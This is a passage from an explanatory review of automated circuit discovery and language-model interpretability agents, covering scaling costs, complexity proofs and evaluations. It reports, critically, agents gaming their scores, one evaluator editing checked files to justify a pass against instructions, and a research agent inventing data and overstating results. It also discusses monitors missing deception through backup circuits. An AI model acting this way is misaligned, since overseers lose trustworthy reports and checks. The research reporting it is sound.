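- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen example, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other. This catches a circuit that is slightly worse on nearly every prompt, even if its average score looks good.
- Independence: once the circuit is disabled, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the performance of the original model. If the two still rise and fall together, the remainder contains something relevant to the task.
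- Minimality: removing any edge should significantly change the circuit's performance. The test uses "inflated" circuits with extra edges for comparison, and corrects for the number of edges tested, since some would appear important by chance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

Redundancy can make it impossible for any circuit to pass all three tests. In the three-edge network, $\{a, c\}$ matches the full score, but the remaining edge $b$ still carries part of the signal, which the independence test is designed to detect. Adding $b$ fixes this, but $\{a, b, c\}$ fails minimality because removing either $b$ or $c$ changes nothing. The circuit $\{a\}$ fails equivalence. No circuit passes all three tests, even though the network is fully understood. Failure can therefore mean either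 that the circuit is wrong or that the model has no single minimal circuit.

### Uses that do not require a unique circuit

One reply is that a circuit doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Two maps of a city can leave out different streets and both get a driver to the station. Li and Subramani hold a cautious version of this view, that circuit discovery can still be useful if researchers are much more careful about what they claim.

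A circuit can be useful even if another circuit would fit equally well. One use is to generate predictions that people then test on the full model. Gao and colleagues' circuit for closing nested lists implied that long lists would cause errors, and the full model made those errors. Another use is to show that a model *can* perform a task by a certain route, since one sufficient circuit establishes that.

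The case for using a discovered circuit is weaker for editing. To change only one behaviour, a researcher needs a circuit specific to it, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that disabling whole heads and MLP layers will damage unrelated tasks. They note that this applies less directly to methods that adjust particular directions in a model's activations.

The reply fails when the conclusion depends on a difference between circuits. If researchers find one circuit before safety training and another afterwards, they cannot infer that the training changed the mechanism, because two runs of the search on an unchanged model can produce circuits that differ just as much. To support that inference, they would at least need to repeat each search and test each circuit on the other's data.

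It also fails for any claim that a behaviour is absent or under control. Disabling $c$ would not prevent a behaviour that can also run through $b$, and a monitor on $c$ alone would miss the behaviour whenever the model used only $b$. A developer who wants to rule out deception would need a circuit that is complete on the inputs that matter, including inputs unlike those used to find it. Faithfulness on a test set drawn from the same templates is little evidence of such completeness.

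## How cost and human effort grow with model size

A circuit that helped rule out deception would have to come from a model that people use, but most circuits described so far come from GPT-2 Small. Conmy and colleagues explain that manual analysis holds the field back from scaling to larger models, to more behaviours, and to complicated behaviours that combine many smaller circuits. Faster search helps most with larger models and much less with the other two, where people still make most of the decisions.

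### Counting edges and runs

A node in a transformer can read from nearly every earlier node, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. In GPT-2 Small, Conmy and colleagues give each head three inputs: a query, a key and a value, which determines what the head copies. If the layers are numbered from 0, a head in layer $\ell$ can read from $13\ell + 1$ nodes, which are the 12 heads and one MLP in each earlier layer plus the token embeddings. An MLP can also read from the 12 heads in its own layer, and the output reads from everything. The total is

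$$36\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(13\ell+1) \;+\; \sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(13\ell+13) \;+\; 157 \;=\; 32{,}491,$$

where 36 is 12 heads times three inputs.

Ten times as many nodes means about 100 times as many edges. CodeLlama-13B, a programming model with 13 billion parameters, has 1,640 heads and MLP layers, compared with 156 in GPT-2 Small. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) count 3,872,820 edges in CodeLlama-13B, 119 times as many as in GPT-2 Small. The number of forward passes in ACDC grows quadratically with the number of nodes, as the notes to Conmy's interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution* also state. Syed and colleagues incorrectly describe this growth as exponential.

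ACDC needs up to one forward pass per edge, and each pass takes more computation in a larger model. CodeLlama-13B has about 119 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small and about 111 times as many parameters. If the computation per pass grows in proportion to the number of parameters, ACDC would need about 13,000 times as much computation on CodeLlama-13B. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are, so it would need only about 111 times as much. It must also calculate a score for every edge, but each score takes far less computation than a run of the model.

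Bhaskar and colleagues timed both methods and their own Edge Pruning, which trains a mask for every edge. They ran all three on IOI in GPT-2 Small using one H100 data-centre GPU, and compared circuits containing about 3.4% of the model's edges.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples | KL divergence, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 11.3 hours | – | 0.92 |
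| EAP | 21 seconds | 43 seconds | 3.4 hours | 3.47 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 49 minutes | 51 minutes | 0.25 |

Scaling up from the times for 200 examples, ACDC would take roughly eight years on one GPU for CodeLlama-13B, and EAP would take roughly 40 minutes. Edge Pruning's time hardly changes with the number of examples because Bhaskar and colleagues fixed the number of training steps.

EAP was fast in this test, but its circuits performed poorly. Choosing at random between the two names gives a KL divergence of 0.69, and the circuits from both EAP and ACDC did worse than that. However, the measure favours Edge Pruning, which trains its masks to minimise KL divergence. EAP did about as well as Edge Pruning in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

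### Memory

Memory use also grows with model size, and the number of runs doesn't measure it. A search that scores or masks edges has to store each node's output separately, for both the clean and the corrupted prompt, whereas a model in normal use can discard each output after adding it to the residual stream. For a 64-token prompt, the outputs for one of the two prompts contain about 8 million numbers in GPT-2 Small and 540 million in CodeLlama-13B, and this total grows in proportion to prompt length.

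Edge Pruning needs even more memory. Each node receives its own blend of clean and corrupted values, so the nodes no longer share one residual stream, and training has to compute gradients through every blend. For CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues split the work across 32 H100s with 600 gigabytes of system memory and processed one example at a time, with prompts of at most 72 tokens. Each run took about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours.

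### What no fast algorithm can guarantee

The number of possible circuits grows exponentially with the number of components. Each component can be included or left out, so the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small alone allow $2^{144}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{43}$. ACDC and EAP examine very few of these. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any efficient algorithm could be guaranteed to find the best circuit.

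Most versions of the circuit-finding problem have no known efficient solution in the worst case. One version asks for a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but no known algorithm can find one in every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. It also remains hard if a circuit slightly larger than the smallest is acceptable, because no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

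Finding a circuit that matches the network on *every* possible input is even harder, since just checking a proposed circuit may require searching through the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap helps explain why circuits that look faithful on a test set fail on other inputs.

They also studied how to control a behaviour by finding a small set of neurons that overlaps with every circuit that could produce it. Disabling that set would break all the circuits at once, including the backups, but finding it is also intractable in the worst case. It is easier to take a given set of suspected backups and test whether the behaviour survives the removal of any combination of them. The difficult part is the number of combinations, which depends on the size of the set, not the size of the model. A set of 20 components has about a million combinations.

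A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known component whose removal breaks it, though the rest may be superfluous. To find one, an algorithm can put the components in a fixed order and remove the first half. If the circuit still works, it removes more, and if not, it puts some back. By halving the interval each time, it finds a point where removing one more component breaks the behaviour. For GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, this takes about 15 tests.

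In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) worked out how the number of tests grows as the requirements on a circuit get stronger. If removing any single component must break the circuit, their algorithm may need a number of tests proportional to the square of the number of components, which is about a billion for GPT-2 Small. The resulting circuit may still not be the smallest. Suppose one node outputs $x_2$, two others both output $x_1$, and the network combines them with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the result is $x_2$. Removing one copy breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves only the $x_2$ node, which gives the correct result by itself.

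These results are worst-case proofs that cover every possible network. Trained networks may have a structure that makes circuit discovery easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their proofs also concern multilayer perceptrons with single neurons as units, so they apply most directly to the MLP layers of a transformer. Adolfi and colleagues attribute ACDC's successes to its being well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which have some of the useful properties of minimal ones. This also explains the superfluous edges that researchers find in its results. Faster computers would let ACDC run on larger models but would not guarantee that the circuits it finds are minimal.

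### Replacing interventions with regression

Searching over features increases the number of possible edges far more than moving to a larger model does. With 30,000 features at each of two layers, there are 900 million possible connections between them. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, published in June, avoid testing these connections by intervention. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model normally on many inputs, records the activations, and looks for earlier features that predict later ones. If $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ hold the feature activations at an earlier and a later layer, it finds the matrix of coefficients $A$ that minimises

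$$\|Z_j - A^{\top} Z_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum |A|.$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the second term is a sparsity penalty. This kind of regression, known as the lasso, sets weak coefficients to exactly 0. With one standardised input and the error averaged over the examples, the penalty moves the coefficient towards 0 by $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda = 0.2$, a coefficient of 0.8 becomes 0.7, and one of 0.05 becomes 0. The nonzero coefficients are the edges of the circuit. The method needs no corrupted prompts or backward passes.

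Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits. It averaged 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1 for EAP-IG, and was about as accurate, averaging 3.16 wrong edges to EAP-IG's 2.98. Its advantage varies by case because the compute for its regression grows with the square of the number of places in the model that a researcher includes, while EAP-IG's compute grows with prompt length. According to Yin and colleagues' formulas, if a researcher includes two places per layer, the prompt length above which the regression takes less compute rises in proportion to the model's depth.

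The largest time saving was on Gemma-2-9B. The task was to predict professions from biographies after training on data in which profession and gender were linked. As in Marks and colleagues' SHIFT, a person looks through the selected features and disables those related to gender. CircuitLasso selected its features in 107 seconds, while SHIFT took 908. The classifier retrained on the remaining features reached 96.9% accuracy with CircuitLasso and 96.0% with SHIFT. This test used features from a single layer, so it did not involve tracing a circuit through the model, which Yin and colleagues did only in GPT-2 Small.

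One feature can also predict another without causing it. In GPT-2 Small, CircuitLasso connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that the two kinds of words occurred together in the training data. They say the method maps the strongest dependencies and warn against treating its coefficients as exact causal effects. To show that one feature influences another, a researcher still has to intervene on the first.

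### The largest runs

The table gives a large run for each main family of methods.

| Method | Model | Task | Compute, where known | Checks on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | Pythia, five sizes | Recalling a word from a repeated list | – | Repeated searches; circuits tested on one another's data |
| AtP\* (Kramár and colleagues) | Pythia-12B | Ranking components by their effect | – | Comparison with actual patching |
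| EAP-IG (Mueller and colleagues) | Llama-3.1 8B | School science questions | – | Faithfulness at ten circuit sizes |
| JuntaLearner (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | Llama-3.1 8B | Five short tasks | 14–16 minutes for the slowest | Loss of the behaviour when the circuit is patched |
| Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | CodeLlama-13B | True-or-false expressions | 32 H100s for about 35 hours | New prompts; one small region examined by hand |
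| Attribution graphs (Ameisen and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Single prompts, such as 36 + 59 | – | Interventions on the original model, with mixed results |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | New models with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | Short Python completions | 100–1,000 times that of a comparable dense model | Removal tests; one failure predicted in advance |
| Weight decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 67-million-parameter model | Next-word prediction | – | Adversarial removal of parts |
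| CircuitLasso (Yin and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B | Professions, from one layer's features | 107 seconds | Accuracy on balanced data |

The CodeLlama-13B run shows that a search can find circuits that researchers have not yet explained. The model had to evaluate expressions such as "((not not True) and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that gave an instruction and another for prompts that gave three worked examples. These had 1,041 and 1,464 edges, less than 0.04% of the edges in the full model. On new prompts, the first circuit was right 79% of the time and the second 87%, compared with 82% and 89% for the full model.

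The circuits share 653 edges, and each works fairly well on the other's prompts, so Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model uses much the same mechanism for both. The edges that differ are harder to interpret. The shared edges make up 35% of the edges found in either circuit. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated searches on the same tasks in GPT-2 Small, pairs of circuits generally overlapped by 50–70%. Some of the difference in CodeLlama-13B may therefore come from the search and not from the prompts.

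Most of each circuit remains unexplained. Bhaskar and colleagues describe two heads that seem to work together. One attends from an "and" or "or" to the value before it, and the other attends from the next value back to the operator and reads the first head's result. They conjecture that the model guesses the value of a nested expression and checks it later, but say that confirming this would require careful interventions. They add that circuits with more than 1,000 edges are still hard to interpret.

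### Work that faster search leaves to people

Yin and colleagues' running times leave out the time a person spends reading the selected features. If each feature in the Gemma-2-9B test took one minute to read, the whole job would take 86 minutes with SHIFT, which selected 71 features after a 15-minute search. It would take 61 minutes with CircuitLasso, which selected 59. CircuitLasso's search is more than eight times as fast, but the whole job would be only 1.4 times as fast, and nearly half of the time saved would come from having fewer features to read.

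Preparing a task also takes judgement. A program can fill in a template thousands of times (Bhaskar and colleagues used 1,000 popular names for each gender in a pronoun task), but someone still has to write the template and decide which small change should reverse the answer. The metric may also be flawed. Bhaskar and colleagues point out that a circuit could do well on the usual Greater-Than metric by always answering 99. A search algorithm given only that metric could not detect the problem. They added a second score that compares only the ten years on either side of the correct boundary.

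Covering more behaviours multiplies this work. Gao and colleagues took about a day to interpret each simple circuit in their sparse models. At that rate, 1,000 behaviours would take one person about four years, even if finding the circuits took no time. Nobody has a list of the behaviours to cover. Conmy and colleagues note that researchers have explained some very small models on all the inputs they were trained for, but that this is currently intractable for language models. Researchers therefore pick individual tasks, and they tend to pick clearly defined ones because a vague behaviour would produce a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret.

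### Longer and more complicated behaviours

More varied prompts can make a circuit search harder even when the model stays the same. On IOI with a single sentence template, Bhaskar and colleagues found ACDC and EAP competitive with Edge Pruning except in the smallest circuits. With 30 templates, Edge Pruning was clearly better, and one of its circuits had less than 40% of the edges of ACDC's but was just as faithful. They suggest that testing edges one at a time, or estimating their effects from a gradient, works well only when the task is simple.

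All these tasks are much simpler than the ones people use language models for in 2026. In the CodeLlama-13B study, each Boolean expression had three to six values, and the answer was one of two words. Current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. As agents, they also run programs, read the results and decide what to do next, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

Existing methods don't extend easily to behaviour that spans many tokens, even with unlimited computing power. A circuit search usually explains one prediction, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning involves 10,000 predictions, and the outcome may depend on only a few of them. Patching also relies on clean and corrupted prompts that match position by position. Once the two runs produce different tokens, the text that follows can differ completely, and there may be no matching value to swap in. Gradients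 don't help across steps because they can't pass through the choice of a token or through an external program.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying one step at a time. For instance, they could treat an agent's decision about whether to delete a file as an ordinary next-token task. The circuit might show that the decision depends on a sentence the agent wrote 50 steps earlier. To explain why the agent wrote that sentence, they would need another set of matched prompts and another search.

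## Language-model agents that run the experiments and explain the parts

Once a search returns edges or features, language models can explain them much faster than people can. Researchers first used language models in fixed pipelines, where people decide what evidence the model receives. They now also build interpretability agents, which gather their own evidence. Both approaches can produce many explanations, but it is hard to tell which are correct.

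### Labelling neurons and features

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes the best-known fixed pipeline, which used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in a version of GPT-2. GPT-4 first writes a short description of what a neuron detects, such as "phrases related to community" (InfoQ, 2023), based on how the neuron activates on some text. It then uses only this description to predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of a text. The description's score depends on how closely the predicted activations match the real ones.

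This version of GPT-2 has 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of their explanations, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI says that most of the well-explained neurons are not very interesting, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a course page, scores rise slowly as the explaining model grows but fall sharply as the model being explained grows.

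Even a high score shows only that the description predicts when a neuron activates. A neuron that activates on full stops might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "activates on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

Researchers now use similar pipelines for the features of sparse autoencoders. Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI, shows a language model some text that activates a feature and asks for a description. It then tests whether a model given that description can pick out the sentences that activate the feature (detection) and the exact tokens that do so (fuzzing). In *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, a project from a research programme's autumn 2025 cohort, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features by hand and judged 19 faulty. Seven described the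 feature's boundaries badly. Another seven described the text that activates the feature, although the feature's main role seemed to be predicting the next token. The other five were wrong or hard to read. For example, Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings" when it responds to tokens that end in "u".

### Letting the model choose its experiments

A fixed pipeline can't run follow-up experiments. If the images that most activate a neuron all show dogs in snow, the explaining model can't check whether the neuron responds to the dogs or to the snow. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that can run such checks on vision models. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a model that takes both images and text, to write Python programs that call a set of provided functions. One function, which MAIA often uses first, returns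 the 15 images in a dataset that most activate a neuron. Others create an image from a description or edit an existing one, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse, so that MAIA can measure how the neuron responds. To reduce confirmation bias, MAIA can also have a new instance of GPT-4V, without the earlier experiments in its context, describe what a group of images has in common.

Rott Shaham and colleagues ran MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three vision models. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images, and, for a quarter of the neurons, with labels from human experts who had MAIA's tools. For each label, a language model wrote seven descriptions of images that should activate the neuron and seven of unrelated images. The researchers pooled the 42 descriptions for each neuron, and a second language model picked the seven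 that fitted each label best and the seven that fitted it least. The researchers then generated images from the chosen descriptions and measured the neuron's activations on them.

Pooling the descriptions helps expose incomplete labels. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one label mentions only trains. The second model may pick a dog image as a poor fit for that label, but the neuron will activate on it anyway. This works only if another method's label has put dogs into the pool. On this test, MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and was often about as good as the experts. Rott Shaham and colleagues still found that people had to steer MAIA away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from a few examples. *AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts.

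Parkhamchuk and Payne built a comparable agent for language-model features, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could write text to test a hypothesis, including examples meant to disprove it, and could strengthen or weaken a feature to see how the model's output changed. They compared the agent with Delphi and with interpretability researchers on 27 features.

| Explanations written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including a third score |
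|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

The experts probably did badly because careful descriptions get lower scores. For one feature, an expert wrote that it activates on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. Most of a feature's activations are weak and messy, and a description that covers them is harder for a language model to apply. The experts followed Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria for a good explanation, so the claim that the experts' explanations were better rests partly on those criteria.

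The agent also learned to optimize for the score. On one feature, it tested four theories, then rephrased its answer 45 times for a gain of two percentage points. It seldom used the tool for changing a feature's strength because the results did not raise its score, even though the tool could have revealed the features that Delphi misdescribed. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

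The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. At that price, labelling the 30 million features that Ameisen and colleagues used for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $12 million to $51 million. Labelling also requires a list of features worth explaining. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a second loop in which an agent writes sets of prompts and looks for features that distinguish between them.

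### Explaining the parts of a circuit

A component's role in a circuit is harder to explain than a single feature because it depends on what the other components do. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent on six published circuits. The smallest has 8 attention heads that complete acronyms, and the largest has 64 that track which object is in which box. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, starts with each component's attention patterns and the results of the logit lens, a method that converts the component's output directly into scores for possible next tokens. It then alternates between hypotheses and experiments until it gives a hypothesis without requesting more tests, which takes 4.5 rounds on average. Claude then groups components with similar explanations. The agent made 6,382 tool calls in total.

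GPT-5 scored the explanations by matching each one to a group description from the original paper. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the group where the researchers had placed that component. This test is easy for some circuits. The Greater-Than circuit, for example, has only two groups, so a random choice would be right half the time.

The agent did well by this measure, but a much simpler one-shot baseline was about as accurate. In that baseline, Claude received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote its explanation in a single pass. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the scoring could not detect what they added. Haklay and colleagues found three reasons to distrust the scoring.

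The published answers may be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a previous-token head, but the agent did not consistently find that pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The label might still hold for many IOI sentences, but an agent that accurately reported the head's mixed behaviour would lose marks.

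The scoring also does not account for how a system reached its answer. On the IOI task, the agent replaced the people with a company and its client to check whether a head depended on names or on grammatical roles. The one-shot system could not run such a check but got the same credit if its final description matched.

The most serious problem is that the models may be able to give the answers without using the experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit. Neither system's output made this obvious. Claude never said that it recognised the task, most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, and it still made mistakes. It could also guess much of the entity-tracking algorithm, which it did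 not appear to have memorised.

### Separating recall from reasoning

Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on recall by corrupting the experimental results on the IOI task. They gave each system the mixture

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{real result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}.$$

The results are real at $\alpha = 0$ and completely scrambled at $\alpha = 1$. A system that looked up each head's published role would do equally well at every noise level. Both systems stayed accurate at moderate noise but got much worse when $\alpha$ rose above 0.7, so they must have used the evidence. The test does not rule out a mixture of evidence and recall. Claude could recognise a Name Mover from its attention pattern and then describe it from memory, and that strategy would also fail when the results were scrambled.

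They also devised a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swapped the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and separately swapped the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

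where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, between the model's predictions before and after each swap.

The silhouette score then measures how well a set of groups fits these distances. If a head's average distance is $p$ to the other heads in its group and $q$ to the heads in the nearest other group, it scores $(q - p)/\max(p, q)$. A head with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.3$ scores 0.67, and a head closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The table shows average scores for five of the six circuits, with each system's best run in brackets.

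| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

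Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, and neither clearly beat the other. Runs varied widely, and the agent's best grouping scored higher than the published one on three circuits. That comparison favors the agent, because its best grouping was selected from many runs using the same score that is reported.

The published groups also score fairly low, which could mean that people grouped the heads imperfectly or that swapping weights is a crude test. Two heads might both copy names but read them from different directions in the residual stream, so swapping their weights would disrupt the model even though their roles match. The score doesn't assess how an explanation is worded, so a system could group the heads correctly and misdescribe every group. Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept.

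### Circuits with known answers

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, June 2026) avoided the recall problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. These circuits have 163 components, and the program specifies what each one does. The study left out the IOI task because models may have memorised it.

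One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", turning "c, x, a" into 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the results. The agent, HyVE, starts by observing a component's activity and writing a hypothesis, for example that the MLP detects "x". It then designs an intervention to test it. For the MLP, it can swap the activity between "x" and other tokens and check whether the fractions change as if the tokens themselves had been swapped. If the hypothesis fails the test, HyVE tries again, up to a total of three attempts. Finally, it assigns each component one of five general roles, describes what that component does, and infers the task of the whole circuit.

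Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. All the figures in the table use a scale of 0 to 1, except test quality, which people rated from 0 to 2 for 17 components.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct general role | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task for the whole circuit | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
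| Correct task, without testing hypotheses | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Quality of planned tests (0–2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The role scores are less impressive than they look because one role, "mapper", accounts for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 0.44. The component descriptions are a better measure of whether the agent understood the mechanism, and no model scored above 0.59 on these.

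The first three models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, and most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because it got array shapes wrong or misused software functions. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests more often missed part of the hypothesis. In one poor example, the component computed the length of a sequence, but the agent guessed only that it "applies a non-linear transformation". The agent then planned to disable the most active neurons, which would not have tested that claim.

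These results partly agree with those of Haklay and colleagues. In both studies, agents gave useful but unreliable explanations, and correct answers were weak evidence of sound research. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, which used the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed stages. It identified the circuit's task as often as HyVE did (0.767), but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it only observed the network's activity, and in 4 it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

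The studies differ on whether running experiments improves the answers. Haklay and colleagues found no consistent gain over the one-shot system, while removing the testing stage from HyVE lowered its accuracy on whole tasks by 1 to 14 percentage points. The two comparisons differ because the one-shot system still received patching results, while HyVE without testing did not. Together, the results suggest that causal evidence helps, but they don't show that an agent has to choose the experiments itself.

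Khan and colleagues then tested the models on a natural circuit, ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had inferred the most tasks on the small networks, got one right and two partly right. Its errors came mainly from treating heads whose output correlated with the answer as causes of the answer.

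### Checking the research by running it

Agents can also write whole studies, with a plan, code and a report, and these need more checking than a single explanation does. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a second agent that does this checking. It tests whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree (coherence), whether the code runs and an independent repetition gives the same results (reproducibility), and whether the finding holds for new data, another model or a related task (generalisation). The checking agent repeats the study without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the expected results.

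In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Tan (2025) described reports that claimed ablation experiments, which disable parts of a network, when the code contained none. In another case, the "validation" of a circuit checked only whether each node appeared in the agent's own list of nodes. Someone who read only the reports would miss both problems.

Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research. Ten were agents' replications of published studies, ten were agents' investigations of open-ended questions, and ten were written by people. An agent repeating the IOI study concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another study, disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. An agent studying acronyms reported a correlation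 of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's, but didn't mention that it had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave a higher correlation of 0.72.

Research done by people also had faults. One repository lacked the code for two sets of experiments in its paper, and another included a notebook that would not open. More than 90% of the 30 studies failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The 90% figure probably overstates the number of wrong findings, because agents often fixed coding errors in their next attempt and a study passed a check only if it passed in all three runs of MechEvalAgent.

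MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts found using the same checklists, plus 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but versions that could not run the code agreed on only about 45% on average. It typically took less than half an hour to check an agent's study, while people took an average of 2.2 hours.

Some of the 51 extra failures came from a stricter reading of the checklist, not from serious errors. MechEvalAgent counted repeated blocks of code as redundant, for example, when the experts did not. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them reviewed each study. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, despite instructions not to, and Bai and colleagues had to restrict its access. Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluating agent.

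### Research agents in use, and what may have dated

*You and Your Research Agent* is Goodfire's own account of several months of work with an agent called Scribe. Goodfire gave Scribe a model of DNA sequences and asked it to find interesting features. Scribe found one related to ribosomal RNA that researchers had already reported in the model's preprint. Goodfire calls this a rediscovery, but if the agent's language model had seen the preprint in training, it may have recalled the feature, as with the IOI circuit. The account consists of chosen examples and gives no success rate, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in automated interpretability.

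Goodfire's description of failures is more persuasive because it runs against the company's interest and matches what Bai and colleagues found. When a bug stopped an experiment, Scribe sometimes invented data to finish the figure. It also described weak results as meaningful and accepted impossibly good results, such as 100% accuracy, that came from errors. Goodfire uses other models as critics to catch such problems, but says that the time people need to check results is now the main bottleneck.

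Goodfire expects many of these failures to disappear as models improve. Some older findings are probably already out of date. GPT-4 did poorly against people in 2023, but that is weak evidence about current models, and an agent's code can now run reliably, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haklay and colleagues' finding that an agent does no better than a one-shot system comes from Claude Opus 4.1, so it needs to be retested with newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer than Opus 4.1, but stronger models have since replaced them too.

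Better models will not fix a score that rewards the wrong explanation, and may exploit it more effectively. Models are also likely to recall published circuits instead of discovering them more often, because each new model can train on more of them. Khan and colleagues could use the Llama circuit partly because it was published after the reported training cutoffs of the models they tested, but the next generation of models will have later cutoffs and could have trained on it.

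## What automated interpretability has given safety research

An agent's correct explanation of a known circuit makes a model safer only if someone uses it to find, prevent or fix unwanted behaviour. Ideally, the explanation would help them do this better than they could by questioning the model.

### From a circuit to a safer model

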